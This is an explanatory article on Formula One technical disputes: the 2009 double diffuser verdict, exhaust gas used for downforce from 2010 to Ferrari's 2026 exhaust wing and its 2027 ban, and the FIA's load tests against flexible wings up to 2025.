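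In *F1's double diffuser affair a Mosley 'lesson' for McLaren and Ferrari*, Adrian Newey, then Red Bull's technical director, claims that the FIA's president, Max Mosley, allowed the design in order to hurt McLaren and Ferrari, the teams leading an association that was challenging his authority. The motive is plausible and could help explain why the FIA defended the design so firmly. But Newey's team was on the losing side, and he offers no evidence beyond the motive. The wording of the rules also allows the judges' reading, so the verdict does not need a political explanation.

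### Whether a team has to ask first

The appellants also accused the three teams of failing to seek clarification under Article 2.4. Renault relied on the mass damper ruling, in which the same court had called it "necessary" to refer to that article for future developments of similar devices. The judges held that a team did not have to ask, even about a new design, because the article says only that clarification "may be sought". Article 2.7 required a team to satisfy the technical delegate and the stewards that its car complied.

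At least one of the three teams had consulted the FIA. Toyota said after the verdict that it had made "full use of the consultation procedure", according to *FIA court backs stewards on Formula One diffusers*. Autosport's sources had earlier said that neither Toyota nor Williams had submitted its design, but that Toyota was thought to have corresponded with the FIA about diffusers. Both accounts can be true, since a team can ask what a rule means without sending in drawings.

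Renault and Red Bull complained that the FIA had previously told them similar ideas were illegal. Red Bull had asked in January 2007 about a break in the reference plane. According to Hughes, Renault had proposed a hidden slot that exploited the permitted tolerances and an inverted angle between the two planes. This design would have had much the same effect as the double diffuser, but with a different legal justification. The FIA said the teams had asked different questions and that it had answered them correctly. The judges did not have to decide whether that was true, because opinions from the FIA's technical department were advisory and could not make a legal car illegal. The refusal Renault received therefore had no legal force, but the team had started the season without a double diffuser.

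Two other complaints failed. The stewards in Australia had given no reasons for their decisions. The judges said fuller reasons might have been preferable, but the appellants' detailed submissions showed that they had understood which arguments had lost. The appellants also warned that every team would now have to spend heavily on a copy. The judges answered that cost was a matter for the FIA when it wrote the rules and had no bearing on whether a car complied with them.

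### What the diffuser was worth

The protesting teams, who had an interest in a high figure, estimated the gain at up to half a second a lap, or about 30 seconds over a 61-lap race. Half a second was a lot in 2009, when at times barely a second separated almost the whole field. Autosport's *Double diffusers set for Formula 1 ban* gives a later estimate that a ban would slow the cars by about one second a lap, but by then the designs had become more elaborate.

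Brawn finished first and second in Australia. Its driver Jenson Button won six of the first seven races, and the team won both championships in its only season under that name. The diffuser cannot account for all of this, because Toyota and Williams also had one from the start and neither won a race that year. Red Bull, which did not have one, was the second-fastest team early in the season and won the third race, in China.

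Brawn had other advantages. Honda had largely given up on its 2008 car by the middle of that year, and three design groups with three wind tunnels had worked on its successor. The car's front wing made better use of the new rules than its rivals' by turning air outwards around the front wheels. Its Mercedes engine was lighter than the Honda engine it replaced and used less fuel. Ferrari and McLaren had fought for the 2008 title until the last race, and both had put much of their effort into a new hybrid system that helped little at first.

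Before the season, Brawn's engineers calculated that their car was nearly two seconds a lap faster than any other, one of them recalls in Formula 1's *Brawn GP engineers 'thought we'd got our sums wrongs'*. That is about four times the protesters' estimate of the diffuser's advantage, but the comparison is loose because the engineers were setting a simulation against other teams' test times. Martin Whitmarsh, who ran McLaren, said in Motor Sport's *Teams in double diffuser race* (2009) that Brawn would not have gone "disappearing backwards" if the court had banned the device. His opinion carries some weight because McLaren had supported the appeals and had little reason to play down the diffuser's value.

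The diffuser's effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the car, however. Brawn's designers had built the car around the extra downforce at the rear, so removing the diffuser at short notice would probably have slowed it by more than half a second a lap. Button's results got worse once rivals had double diffusers, but Brawn had also made many of its staff redundant and could afford few improvements. Most likely, the diffuser was the largest single advantage that anyone can identify, but the car's other advantages together were worth more.

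### Copies, and the ban for 2011

The protesting teams had been developing their own versions in case they lost. Renault and McLaren raced theirs in China, days after the verdict. Briatore had the seats taken out of his private jet to carry Renault's new floors there, but customs then delayed the floors. Hughes puts Renault's bill at £5 million. Red Bull had the hardest job because its rear suspension met the gearbox where the diffuser opened out, and the team eventually raised the gearbox to make room. Christian Horner, its team principal, called the result "almost a B-spec car".

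The FIA's plan to halve downforce had largely failed by the first race. Lowe told Cooper that the working group had expected the teams to recover to about 70 per cent of the old level by then, but that they had reached 80 to 85 per cent, "particularly with the double diffusers". Most studies found about as much overtaking in 2009 as in 2008, according to Straw, although Lowe and Symonds thought cars could follow each other slightly more closely. Brawn told Straw that the FIA should have aimed for a 75 per cent cut, because the teams' engineers would eventually have reduced it to 50.

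By early 2010 the teams expected to have more downforce than at the end of 2008, before the new rules took effect. Their technical representatives and the FIA voted to ban double diffusers from 2011, according to Autosport's *Double diffusers banned from 2011* (2010). The design survived for two seasons partly because every team had by then spent so much on it. Some teams objected to the ban because they would have to redesign their gearboxes and rear suspension again.

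The FIA's *2011 F1 Technical Regulations* (2011) closed the loophole by extending the slice test forwards. Two new articles covered the visible floor from beside the cockpit back to the end of the diffuser. Any vertical, crosswise cut through this area had to form one continuous line across most of the car's width. A cut through one of the openings would fail, because it would show the side floor at one height and the central strip five centimetres lower, with nothing joining them. The FIA left the waiver that the three teams had relied on unchanged, but it no longer helped them at the rear of the car.

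The new rules also allowed fully enclosed holes only towards the front of the floor. The FIA replaced the old limit on the opening for the engine starter, "minimum required access", with a maximum area of 3,500 square millimetres. It also lowered the diffuser from 175 millimetres to 125. The teams were already trying to recover the lost downforce another way, by blowing exhaust gas into the diffuser.

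## Exhaust gas used for downforce, 2010 to 2027

A Formula One engine produces a lot of hot, fast exhaust gas, and in 2010 and 2011 teams aimed it at the diffuser to gain downforce. The FIA tried to limit how the engines ran but dropped the limits after one race. It then made teams move the exhaust pipes, first in 2012 and again in 2014. The second move largely stopped the practice for twelve seasons. In 2026 Ferrari put a small wing behind the exhaust, which the FIA has banned from 2027.

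### Why the gain came and went with the throttle

The engines of 2011 had a capacity of 2.4 litres, and the FIA's rules limited them to 18,000 revolutions a minute. Each cylinder of a four-stroke engine fills once every two revolutions, so at full throttle and maximum revs the engine drew in about 360 litres of air a second. If the exhaust gas was at 800 degrees Celsius after combustion, it would take up nearly four times the volume of the air that went in. Through two pipes with a bore of 75 millimetres, it would leave at about 150 metres a second, or 540 kilometres an hour, which is more than twice the speed of the car in a fast corner.

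The jet's direct push is small. About 0.43 kilograms of gas leaves each second, so even a jet pointing straight up would press the car down with only 65 newtons, one per cent of the car's weight. The gain comes from the jet's effect on the surrounding air. F1 Dictionary's *Exhaust-Blown Diffuser in F1* says the jet speeds up the flow through the diffuser and energises the boundary layer, the slow air next to the surface, so the air can follow a steep diffuser further before it breaks away. Flow Racers' *What Was The Blown Diffuser In F1?* explains that a jet on each side also keeps turbulent air from the rear tyres out of the diffuser.

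The 2011 ban on double diffusers still allowed slots in the outermost 50 millimetres of the floor. Red Bull routed its exhausts through the floor in this strip, according to Beamer (2011), and by June most leading teams had copied the layout. Other routes worked less well. The hole for the engine starter, which the FIA had just restricted, let through too little gas to matter much. Mercedes blew its gas over the top of the floor, which lowered the pressure just behind the diffuser and therefore under the car. But this overheated the rear tyres, and the team had to add a vane to steer air away from them.

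When the driver lifted off the accelerator for a corner, the throttles closed and the flow of exhaust gas collapsed. The car lost the extra downforce just when it needed grip to brake and turn.

One remedy was to cut the fuel and ignition but keep the throttles open, so that the engine still pumped plain air through the exhaust. Formula 1 Dictionary's *Engine Off* calls this "cold blowing". But cool air takes up much less room than exhaust gas. In the example above, it would leave the pipes at only about 40 metres a second, or somewhat more once the engine had warmed it. That is slower than the air passing the car in a fast corner.

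Hot blowing gave a stronger jet. The engine kept burning fuel when the driver lifted off the throttle, but the spark came late, which engineers call retarding the ignition. Much of the fuel therefore burned when the piston was already most of the way down, or in the exhaust. The gas came out hot and fast but did little work on the pistons, so the car could still slow down.

The engine trade magazine High Power Media writes in *Formula One exhausts* that exhaust flow had "a very potent effect indeed" on a car's performance, but gives no figure. The extra fuel burned suggests a minimum for the gain. Beamer reports Renault's estimate that its engines burned around 10 per cent more fuel in a race than the year before because of the late ignition. If a car normally started with 150 kilograms of fuel, and each extra ten kilograms slowed it by 0.3 seconds a lap (both typical figures for the time),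 the additional 15 kilograms slowed it by 0.45 seconds on the first lap and almost nothing on the last. The average is a little over 0.2 seconds a lap, and a team would hardly have accepted that unless it expected to gain more. In qualifying, where a car needs fuel for only a few laps, teams increased the exhaust flow further with a more extreme engine map (the settings that govern throttle, fuel and ignition).

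### The limit that lasted one race

The FIA first wrote to the teams about engine maps on 12 May 2011, shortly before the Spanish Grand Prix. In *Q & A* (Autosport, 2011), the FIA explains that it acted on its own initiative after "quite extreme, and hitherto unseen, engine mapping" came to light. It had assumed that any aerodynamic benefit was incidental to the engine's job of producing torque, the turning force that drives the wheels. It also worried about how much the teams would spend developing the maps during the season.

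The legal basis was weak. The 2011 rules had only one sentence on exhausts, which allowed no more than two exits. Article 5.5.3 required the ends of the pedal's travel to match the throttles' minimum and maximum positions. It called the minimum "nominal idle" but gave no figure for how far open the throttles could be there. An engine with a very late spark needs extra air to keep turning, so its throttles can be well open at idle.

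The FIA turned instead to Article 3.15, the rule on movable aerodynamic devices that it had used against Renault's mass damper. In answers that the fan forum Clip the Apex reposted, the FIA argued that an exhaust's purpose is to carry gas out of the engine, that it no longer does this when the driver is off the throttle, and that its purpose must then be to influence the aerodynamics. This argument fits cold blowing fairly well, but a hot-blown engine is still burning fuel off the throttle and has to get rid of the gas.

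The FIA asked whether a team had created an engine map for any reason other than producing torque. Under the court's broad 2006 reading, which ignored purpose, a moving throttle on a car with a blown diffuser would be illegal even at full power. The FIA therefore needed a test of purpose to avoid banning the whole layout. But officials then had to know why an engineer had chosen a setting, and engine makers could nearly always offer another reason.

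Blanket limits were hard to write because some teams had legitimate reasons for similar settings and the throttles differed in design. The FIA postponed the limits until the British Grand Prix in July. In the meantime it turned to the parc fermé rules, which were simpler to enforce and forbade teams from changing engine maps between qualifying and the race. Teams had been using extreme maps in qualifying, then switching to ones that were easier on the engine for the race. On 14 June the FIA told them that, starting with the next race, in Valencia, they would have to race with the map they had used in qualifying.

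When the driver was off the pedal, the limits for the British Grand Prix allowed a throttle opening of 10 per cent at 10,000 revolutions a minute, rising to 20 per cent at 18,000. Mercedes, citing reliability, persuaded the FIA to let its engines keep burning fuel in four of their eight cylinders. Renault, which supplied Red Bull, then asked for a 50 per cent opening, also for reliability. Autosport's *FIA confirms off-throttle diffusers will be allowed all season* reports that the FIA granted the request but withdrew permission on the Saturday morning, which infuriated Red Bull. The FIA said that last-minute information had made the request hard to refuse, but that it then decided it had "conceded too much".

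Both manufacturers may have been telling the truth. An engine developed around one throttle setting can have problems at another, and Renault knew far more about its own engine than the FIA did. But Renault also supplied engines to a team that had much to lose from the limits, and the FIA had only a day or two to judge the claim.

The FIA's president asked for talks with all the teams. On Sunday morning Ferrari and Sauber, which both used Ferrari engines, refused to drop the new limits, but by evening they were willing. Every team returned to the Valencia rules, under which it could choose any map but had to use the same one for qualifying and the race. The teams also promised not to protest against one another's maps or exhausts for the rest of the season. The stewards therefore never had to decide whether Article 3.15 covered off-throttle blowing, which the FIA still considered "arguably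 illegal".

### Bending the jet downwards

The teams had already agreed to move the exhaust pipes for 2012. The FIA expected this to keep any aerodynamic benefit "to an absolute minimum", so it left the engine maps unrestricted.

The new rules restricted the position of the pipe's last ten centimetres. This section had to be circular, 75 millimetres in diameter, and end between 250 and 600 millimetres above the reference plane, 500 to 1,200 millimetres from the rear axle and 200 to 500 from the car's centre line (Beamer, 2012). The FIA's *2013 F1 Technical Regulations* (2012) repeat these dimensions and require the pipe to point upwards at between 10 and 30 degrees. Even with the lowest and rearmost position and the shallowest angle, a straight jet would cross the rear axle about 340 millimetres above the reference plane, more than twice as high as the top of the diffuser.

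But a jet does not have to go straight. It drags the surrounding air along with it, and where there is a surface on one side, less air can flow in to replace what it takes. The pressure on that side falls and the jet bends towards the surface. If the surface curves gently away, the jet follows it. This is the Coanda effect. For a jet of density ρ, speed v and thickness h that follows a curve of radius R, the pressure difference across the jet is roughly

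Δp = ρ v² h / R

This comes to about 1,100 pascals, just over one per cent of atmospheric pressure, for the 75-millimetre-thick hot jet in the earlier example and a curve with a radius of half a metre. Teams shaped the bodywork behind the pipe into a ramp that carried the gas down towards the outer edges of the diffuser, and the air flowing down over the sloping bodywork helped push the gas the same way.

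The drafters had tried to keep bodywork away from the exhaust jet. The 2013 rules required an empty cone from the pipe's exit back to the rear axle. The cone widened by only three degrees on each side, while a jet in still air widens by about 11. A jet in moving air spreads less, but its edges could still touch legal bodywork just outside the cone.

After the first two tests of 2012, Beamer thought the evidence suggested that teams were still using exhaust gas for downforce, and found McLaren's design one of the more interesting. Teams questioned each other's exhausts, but Charlie Whiting accepted every team's reading of the new rule, according to Auto123's *FIA press release* (2012). He had little choice, since the rule set the position of the pipe but not the path of the gas. Flow Racers describes the Coanda exhausts of 2012 and 2013 as a "less potent form" of the blown diffuser.

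### Red Bull's torque map

Because the exhaust pipes were further from the diffuser, teams had more reason to increase the flow of gas. At the British Grand Prix in July 2012, Red Bull introduced a closed chamber connected to its exhaust. *Decoding the Red Bull engine map controversy* (Hughes, 2012) explains that gas filled the chamber under pressure while the driver was on the throttle and escaped when he lifted off. This gave a short burst of off-throttle blowing without any special engine setting.

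At the next race, in Germany, data from both Red Bulls showed Jo Bauer, the FIA's technical delegate, that their engines were producing significantly less torque in the middle of the rev range at full throttle than at earlier races. Teams don't normally want less torque, but Hughes's educated guess is that Red Bull was retarding the ignition at those engine speeds, giving up some torque for a stronger flow through the exhaust. Red Bull could also have wanted the weaker mid-range torque itself, because it can help the rear tyres grip as the car leaves a corner. Autosport's *The FIA's Red Bull engine investigation at the German Grand Prix* (2012) refers to a "traction control-style effect".

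The FIA had rewritten Article 5.5.3 since 2011 to refer to torque instead of the throttle's position. Pressing the pedal fully had to demand torque "equal to or greater than the maximum engine torque at the measured engine speed". Bauer took "maximum engine torque" to mean the most the engine could produce, which he knew from earlier races. Red Bull took it to mean the most the engine could produce with the map it was running that day. The car complied on that reading, because the map set the maximum.

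Bauer reported the cars to the stewards, and added that the map altered the cars' aerodynamic characteristics in breach of a technical directive. Autosport thought the stewards might exclude both drivers. The stewards met the team and Renault, and about three hours after Bauer's report they announced that they would take no action. They wrote in the FIA's *Red Bull avoid sanction* (2012) that they "do not accept all the arguments of the team" but that, as the rule was written, the map "does not breach the text". Their statement does not mention the directive.

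The rules did not clearly settle whether the map was legal, though Hughes calls it fully legal and regards such designs as a legitimate part of the competition. Article 5.5.5 already required that the torque demand at any given engine speed not fall as the driver pressed the pedal further, so full pedal always gave the highest torque on the map. If "maximum engine torque" meant only the maximum on that map, as Red Bull argued, any map that satisfied Article 5.5.5 would also satisfy Article 5.5.3, which would have made Article 5.5.3 almost pointless. Bauer's reading gave Article 5.5.3 a separate purpose, but it required a comparison with earlier races that the article did not mention, and the stewards were being asked to punish a team for failing to make that comparison.

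Within days, the FIA clarified the rules to require a baseline map from each team for comparison, according to The Independent's *FIA closes Red Bull loophole*, and Red Bull had to change its settings. This fix was much quicker than the 2011 attempt because only one team was known to be affected, it could go back to settings it had already raced, and nobody could plausibly say that those settings would damage the engine.

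### The central exhaust and the space behind it

The FIA moved the exhaust again for 2014, when new turbocharged V6 engines arrived. Autosport (2013) reported that each car had a single tailpipe, which had to end 170 to 185 millimetres behind the rear axle and 350 to 500 millimetres above the floor. Its last 150 millimetres pointed upwards at five degrees. The gas emerged well above the diffuser, near the car's centreline, and the rules banned bodywork behind the pipe that could divert it downwards. The turbocharger also took energy from the gas before it reached the pipe.

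These rules ended the blown diffuser. Exhaust blowing under the rear wing still "featured on cars in the 2010s", writes Hughes (2026) in *TECH ANALYSIS*, until limits on dimensions effectively ruled that out too.

In its 2026 rewrite of the rules, the FIA redrew the boxes that limit bodywork at the back of the car to make room for two rear-wing pillars and a new tail section. According to PlanetF1's *Ferrari unveils radical exhaust flap ahead of F1 2026 aero fight* (2026), this had the side effect of permitting bodywork behind the exhaust, which earlier rules had been written to prevent. Nikolas Tombazis admits in The Race's *What's behind F1's set of 2027 aero bans* (2026): "We didn't expect, for example, the exhaust solutions to be there."

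Ferrari's engineers noticed that the FIA's 2026 rules measured two neighbouring parts of the car from different points. The exhaust has to end between 390 and 400 millimetres behind the rear axle, but the box that the tail bodywork must fit within moves with the gearbox. The differential, which splits the drive between the rear wheels, may sit up to 60 millimetres in front of or behind the axle line. Ferrari put it as far back as it could, which moved the tail box back while the exhaust stayed where it was. This left room behind the exhaust for a small, steeply angled wing.

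Hughes describes the limit differently, as a ban on low bodywork more than six centimetres behind the driveshafts, which carry power from the differential to the wheels. Taken literally, that would stop the bodywork well short of the exhaust. *Ferrari's F1 2026 solution rivals can't copy* (The Race, 2026) describes a tail box that moves with the gearbox, an account that fits the written rules better. The FIA also unintentionally helped Ferrari in December 2025 by enlarging the tail box, mainly upwards, which let the team raise the bodywork far enough to cover the exhaust.

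The layout was awkward to build. With the differential 60 millimetres behind the wheels' axis, the driveshafts run at an angle of about seven degrees if they are half a metre long, and their joints must tolerate that angle as the suspension moves. Ferrari also had to make the gearbox casing narrow enough not to obstruct the middle of the diffuser. The team went through a long FIA approval process and first ran the wing in public at the second Bahrain test in February, two weeks before the season began. *FIA clears Ferrari's new blown winglet* (2026) reported the FIA's approval on 19 February.

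The wing extends the diffuser upwards and backwards, helps to draw air out of it, and turns exhaust gas towards the underside of the rear wing. Hughes suspects that the main gain comes from the diffuser and that the exhaust is a secondary benefit. But the gas is more useful than it was in recent years, because the new power units often keep the engine running hard in corners to charge the battery. The exhaust can therefore keep blowing when the driver is asking for little or no power. Engineers in 2011 had to burn extra fuel to get this effect, which comes from normal running in 2026.

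### Rival wings and the 2027 ban

Rivals could not easily copy Ferrari during the season. Hughes says a team would have had to redesign its transmission around the angled driveshafts, and RacingNews365's *Ferrari technical trick to be banned from F1* (2026) mentions the cost of a new rear crash structure. Haas, which buys these parts from Ferrari, was the one team that might have managed it.

Other teams found a different loophole. The rules let a team fit a "support" between the tailpipe and the tail, inside a small box that the team could turn to any angle. Mercedes shaped its support as a winglet and raced it from the Miami Grand Prix, about ten weeks after Ferrari's wing appeared. McLaren and Red Bull also used the allowance. These winglets were less powerful than Ferrari's wing, according to *FIA bans Ferrari style exhaust wings in F1 2027* (2026), but they did not require a new gearbox.

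The FIA accepted that all the designs were legal but feared that they would become more extreme. It agreed a change with the teams' technical directors, and the World Motor Sport Council ratified it in June. From 2027, only the tailpipe may lie inside a cylinder that surrounds the end of the pipe, continues behind it and is 20 millimetres wider than the pipe's bore. The FIA also deleted the allowance for supports, as The Race's *F1 bans Ferrari-pioneered exhaust wings for 2027* (2026) reports, so the change closes both loopholes. Like the cone of 2013, the cylinder is narrower than the jet once it has spread, and the cylinder does not widen at all. A team could still reach the edge of the jet if it found somewhere else to put bodywork, though the FIA has also tightened the rules for the surrounding area.

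### Weaker, slower to copy or dearer

Later uses of exhaust gas were probably less effective than the blown diffusers of 2011, although the evidence is mostly the judgement of technical journalists rather than lap times. Flow Racers says the Coanda exhausts were weaker, and The Race doesn't expect Ferrari's wing to bring gains like those from the double diffuser or the 2011 blown diffusers. The main reason for the decline was the rules on where the exhaust pipe ended. Little came of the 2011 limits on engine maps except a ban on switching maps after qualifying, and they led to arguments about reliability, whereas a pipe's position could simply be measured.

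The fixes did not steadily make the idea slower to copy. Most of the leading teams had imitated Red Bull's layout by June 2011, three months into the season. In 2026 no team could reproduce Ferrari's hardware within three months, but at least three had a weaker substitute in less than that time. Much of the delay came from Ferrari's decision to build its gearbox around the wing. The FIA's boxes also contributed, because they left so little space that a full-sized wing needed a special gearbox.

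Every version sacrificed some performance. In 2011 the teams burned more fuel, and in 2012 Red Bull apparently lost torque. Ferrari's wing adds drag and obstructs the exhaust, which is believed to reduce engine power by about 10 kilowatts, or 13 horsepower. These losses may exceed the benefit at some circuits. During first practice in Austria, on the day the FIA published the ban, the team took the wing off one of its cars to find out whether the car would be faster without it at tracks such as Monza, where drag matters most.

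## Wings that pass the test and bend on the track

A fixed wing like Ferrari's slows the car on the straights. To avoid that, teams have long built front and rear wings that bend at high speed and spring back when the car slows. The FIA checks that wings are rigid by pushing on them while the car stands still, but engineers have learned to build wings that pass this test and still bend in the airflow on the track.

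### What a wing gains by bending

At top speed nearly all of a car's power goes into overcoming drag. Write ρ for the density of air, v for the car's speed, and C for its drag area, a measure of how much air resistance its shape creates. The power needed is

P = ½ ρ C v³

RacingNews365's *FIA issues technical directive outlawing flexi wings as Red Bull implicated* describes how a rear wing tilts back and flattens as the load on it grows, then recovers its downforce as the car brakes. With the same power, a car with three per cent less drag can go about one per cent faster, which adds about three kilometres an hour to a top speed of 330. This may save only a few hundredths of a second on a long straight, but the driver gives up little for it.

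A front wing that flattens also improves the car's balance. The cars of 2022 to 2025 ran very close to the ground, and their front wings became more powerful as the air pressed the nose down, according to Mitchell-Malm in *What you should know about F1's flexi-wing clampdown at Spanish GP*. In fast corners the front tyres had too much grip compared with the rear, so the back of the car tended to slide. In slow corners the front tended to slide instead. A rigid wing had to be a compromise between the two, while a flexible one could be steep in slow corners and flatter in fast ones.

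In 2010 Red Bull seemed to want its front wing to bend downwards, because a front wing makes more downforce close to the track. *FIA to double wing deflection tests* (2010) reported that slow-motion television pictures from Hungary appeared to show the ends of the wing running below the required height of 85 millimetres.

### Stiff for the inspector, soft for the air

Article 3.15, the rule that the FIA had used against Renault's mass damper, required aerodynamic parts to stay immobile in relation to the car. Taken literally, it would have made every wing illegal. Tim Goss, then the FIA's technical director for single-seaters, says in the FIA's *Flexible strategies* (2023) that "quite clearly things cannot be totally rigid." The FIA therefore sets a test load and a maximum deflection, and the teams treat that maximum as an allowance. Under the FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Regulations* (2025), a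 part that passes a load test counts as rigid "for the deflection tested".

Carbon fibre lets engineers choose how a wing flexes within the permitted limit. They build the wing from thin layers, each much stiffer along its fibres than across them. Fibres that run from one end of the wing to the other resist bending, while diagonal fibres resist twisting. A wing with many lengthwise fibres and few diagonal ones is hard to bend and easy to twist.

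Suppose, for illustration, that such a wing bends one millimetre for every 100 newtons of force and twists one degree for every 50 newton-metres of torque. An inspector pushes down with 1,000 newtons, exactly on the line about which the wing twists. The wing sinks ten millimetres and does not twist. On the track, the air pushes down with the same force, but 100 millimetres behind that line. The wing again sinks ten millimetres, but the force now also produces a torque of 100 newton-metres, which twists the wing by two degrees. If the wing measures 300 millimetres from front to back, its rear edge drops about ten millimetres further than its front edge. The wing is therefore flatter on the track than it was in the test, even though the inspector measured it accurately.

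The air can also push harder than the inspector does. Its force grows with the square of speed, so a wing that carries 1,000 newtons at 200 kilometres an hour carries 2,250 at 300. A test at 1,000 newtons reveals nothing about what happens above that load. Autosport's *Abu Dhabi GP tech analysis* suggests that a team could use a spring to hold a part steady during the test and let it move under higher loads. (The 2026 dispute over compression ratios arose from a similar gap, because the FIA measured the engines cold.)

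A cruder trick would be to fit a stiff wing for the test and race a different one. The FIA often tests cars in parc fermé to prevent this.

### The tests since 2010

In the late 1990s, the FIA introduced a test that pulls back on the rear wing, after tilting wings had failed and sent cars off the circuit, according to *F1 braced for flexi-wing showdown in Baku*. The later changes had more to do with performance. In the table, 1,000 newtons is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms.

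| Date | Part | Load | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2010 | Front wing, at its ends | 500 N | 10 mm |
| Belgian Grand Prix, August 2010 | Front wing, at its ends | 1,000 N | 20 mm, in proportion to the load |
| French Grand Prix, June 2021 | Rear wing | 750 N and 1,000 N, at different points | 1° of rotation, with a 20% tolerance for the first month |
| Singapore Grand Prix, September 2023 | Joints of both wings | No new load | No designed movement between neighbouring parts |
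| September 2024 | McLaren's rear wing | No new load | FIA asks McLaren to stop the flap from flexing |
| Australian Grand Prix, March 2025 | Gap between the rear wing's two elements | 75 kg at either end | Gap may change by 2 mm |
| Chinese Grand Prix, March 2025 | Same gap | 75 kg | 0.75 mm |
| Japanese Grand Prix, April 2025 | Same gap | 75 kg | 0.5 mm |
| Spanish Grand Prix, June 2025 | Front wing | 1,000 N on both sides, or on one | 10 mm or 15 mm (before: 15 mm or 20 mm) |
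| Spanish Grand Prix, June 2025 | Front-wing flap | 60 N | 3 mm (before: 5 mm) |
| 2026 season | Front wing | 1,000 N on both sides, or on one | 15 mm or 20 mm |
| 2026 season | Front-wing flap | 60 N | 10 mm |
| 2026 season | Rear wing | About 1,000 N at each of two points | 6 mm and 1° |

In 2010 the FIA doubled both the load in its wing test and the permitted deflection, so the required stiffness stayed at 50 newtons per millimetre. Any wing that bent in proportion to the load and passed the old test would also pass the new one. The FIA was looking for wings that stayed stiff up to 500 newtons and then softened, as Autosport's *FIA to ramp up wing tests for Belgium* explains.

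Motorsport Week's *Red Bull wings pass FIA tests in Belgium* (2010) reported that Red Bull passed without modifying its wing. Before the test, *New front wing tests for Spa but will they halt RBR* had suggested that the wing would fail, because rivals suspected it of bending by as much as 25 millimetres at high speed. But a wing that was just stiff enough to pass would bend that far under a load of 1,250 newtons at its end, and the air could plausibly have had the same effect. Gary Anderson, Autosport's technical adviser, watched the cars ride the kerbs in Belgium and wrote in *Spa tech review* that Red Bull's wing still moved much more than McLaren's. Movement over kerbs shows that a wing is flexible, but it doesn't show how far the air bends it.

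Ross Brawn, whose team had become Mercedes, accepted that the suspect cars passed the tests and argued that the tests must therefore be wrong. His rivals had failed to get his double diffuser banned a year earlier, and he acknowledged the parallel: "I've been there myself." He also worried about cost, saying that neither Mercedes nor McLaren knew how to make such a wing and that both would have to spend money finding out if the FIA allowed it.

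### Red Bull's exclusion in 2014

Red Bull, however, was excluded from qualifying at the Abu Dhabi Grand Prix in November 2014. Jo Bauer reported both of its cars after the session because their front-wing flaps, the adjustable elements at the back of the wing, were "designed to flex under aerodynamic load", which in his opinion did not comply with Article 3.15 (Bauer, 2014). The stewards agreed. Daniel Ricciardo and Sebastian Vettel lost fifth and sixth on the grid and had to start from the back (*Red Bull excluded from qualifying for front wing infringement*, 2014). The team accepted the decision but complained that the FIA had singled it out when other teams were reading the rules the same way.

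Autosport's analysis points out that the only front-wing load test in the rules at the time did not cover the flaps. Red Bull therefore had no test result to rely on, and the stewards applied the general requirement of rigidity directly. The FIA did not publish what it had found, but Bauer's word "designed" suggests that it found evidence in the flaps' construction. Bending alone would hardly have distinguished them, since a camera on a Williams appeared to show its flaps deflecting too, and the FIA considered that car legal.

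Red Bull did not appeal, so no court had to decide how far an untested part may bend, or how to tell a flap designed to flex from one that flexes unintentionally. A test makes such disputes easier to settle. F1i's *The FIA inflexible on front wing stiffness* describes a directive that called for stricter front-wing tests because the FIA had been loading only the outer ends, which left other parts free to flex.

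### Dots, cameras and loose joints

By 2021 the argument had moved to rear wings. Ferrari, Red Bull and Alfa Romeo were reportedly exploiting flexibility the most, while Mercedes and McLaren denied doing so. The FIA's new limit on rotation addressed twisting that a measurement of vertical movement can miss.

The FIA also told the teams to put 12 dots, each ten millimetres across, on the rear wing, where a backward-facing camera could film them. An analyst can measure how the dots move relative to one another. For example, if two dots are 200 millimetres apart from front to back, a tilt of one degree lowers one by about 3.5 millimetres relative to the other. The FIA introduced the dots in Azerbaijan, one race before the new tests began, so it had a record of how the wings moved before teams had to stiffen them.

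Video shows how wings bend on a moving car under real load, but the FIA has mainly used it to find where the static tests are too weak. Its 2026 rules require markers on the bodywork and let officials demand extra cameras, but they don't limit how far the bodywork can move on film. Such a limit would probably be hard to apply fairly, because the load on a wing changes with speed, wind and the wake of other cars. The camera's angle can also make the footage misleading.

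By 2023 some teams were getting extra movement from the joints. The Race's *Everything you need to know about F1's wing rules clampdown* describes the directive that followed, TD018. Goss expected a wing to bend fairly evenly along its length, like a beam, and did not want it to pivot or slide where it met the plate at its end. The directive banned wing elements that slid or rotated relative to the parts holding them. It also banned soft trailing edges that kept a bending wing from cracking, and rubbery or very thin material at the junctions. Teams had to submit drawings of the joints, and inspectors began to load and unload parts more quickly to expose relative movement.

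The FIA said it would consider such designs illegal "regardless of conformity with the load tests". It now held that a wing could pass every test and still break the general rule on rigidity, though a team could have disputed this before the stewards.

McLaren's rear wing became an obvious subject for that dispute in September 2024. At the Azerbaijan Grand Prix, which McLaren won, a camera showed the front edge of the wing's flap bending at speed and widening the gap between the flap and the main element. Straw and Mitchell-Malm write in *McLaren must adapt controversial F1 rear wing* that people likened the effect to a small version of DRS, the drag reduction system. DRS opened the same gap by tilting the flap, but drivers could use it only when the rules allowed.

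The wing had passed all the tests, and the FIA did not at first intend to ask for changes. It changed its mind after complaints, primarily from Red Bull, and conversations with McLaren, according to the BBC's *McLaren to modify wing after complaints from rivals*. McLaren agreed to alter the wing but maintained that it was legal, so the stewards never ruled on it. The team probably lost little by agreeing, because it used this wing only at fast circuits and few of those remained on the calendar.

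For 2025 the FIA added a test of the gap itself, with a limit of two millimetres. After seeing camera footage from the first race, it decided this limit was too generous, and by the third race it had cut it to half a millimetre (FIA, *Staying ahead of the curve*, 2025).

### The front-wing change of 2025

The FIA took longer to act on front wings. It had filmed them on every car from the 2024 Belgian Grand Prix onwards, and Nikolas Tombazis initially indicated that the tests would stay the same for 2025. In January, however, the FIA announced tougher ones. "With the benefit of hindsight, I would have rather not said that," Tombazis said of his earlier comment. He explained that the data showed deflections were likely to keep growing.

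The new limits applied from the Spanish Grand Prix, the ninth of 24 races, so that teams would not have to scrap wings they had already made. Some teams objected that the delay let anyone with a very flexible wing benefit from it for another third of a season. A front wing that had only just passed the old test with a load on both sides now had to be 50 per cent stiffer, and a flap that had only just passed had to be 67 per cent stiffer.

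This came close to a natural experiment, since one rule changed for everyone on a known date mid-season and rivals had said in advance what they expected. According to Hughes (2025), in *Overhyped flexi-wing clampdown repeated a 2001 F1 story*, Red Bull predicted early in the season that McLaren would no longer dominate, but had begun to retreat from this before the race. By then Red Bull's Christian Horner allowed that the change might have "zero impact on the running order". Fred Vasseur, who ran Ferrari, thought it could be "a gamechanger for everybody" because no team knew how it would affect the others. McLaren said all along that it did not depend on flexible wings.

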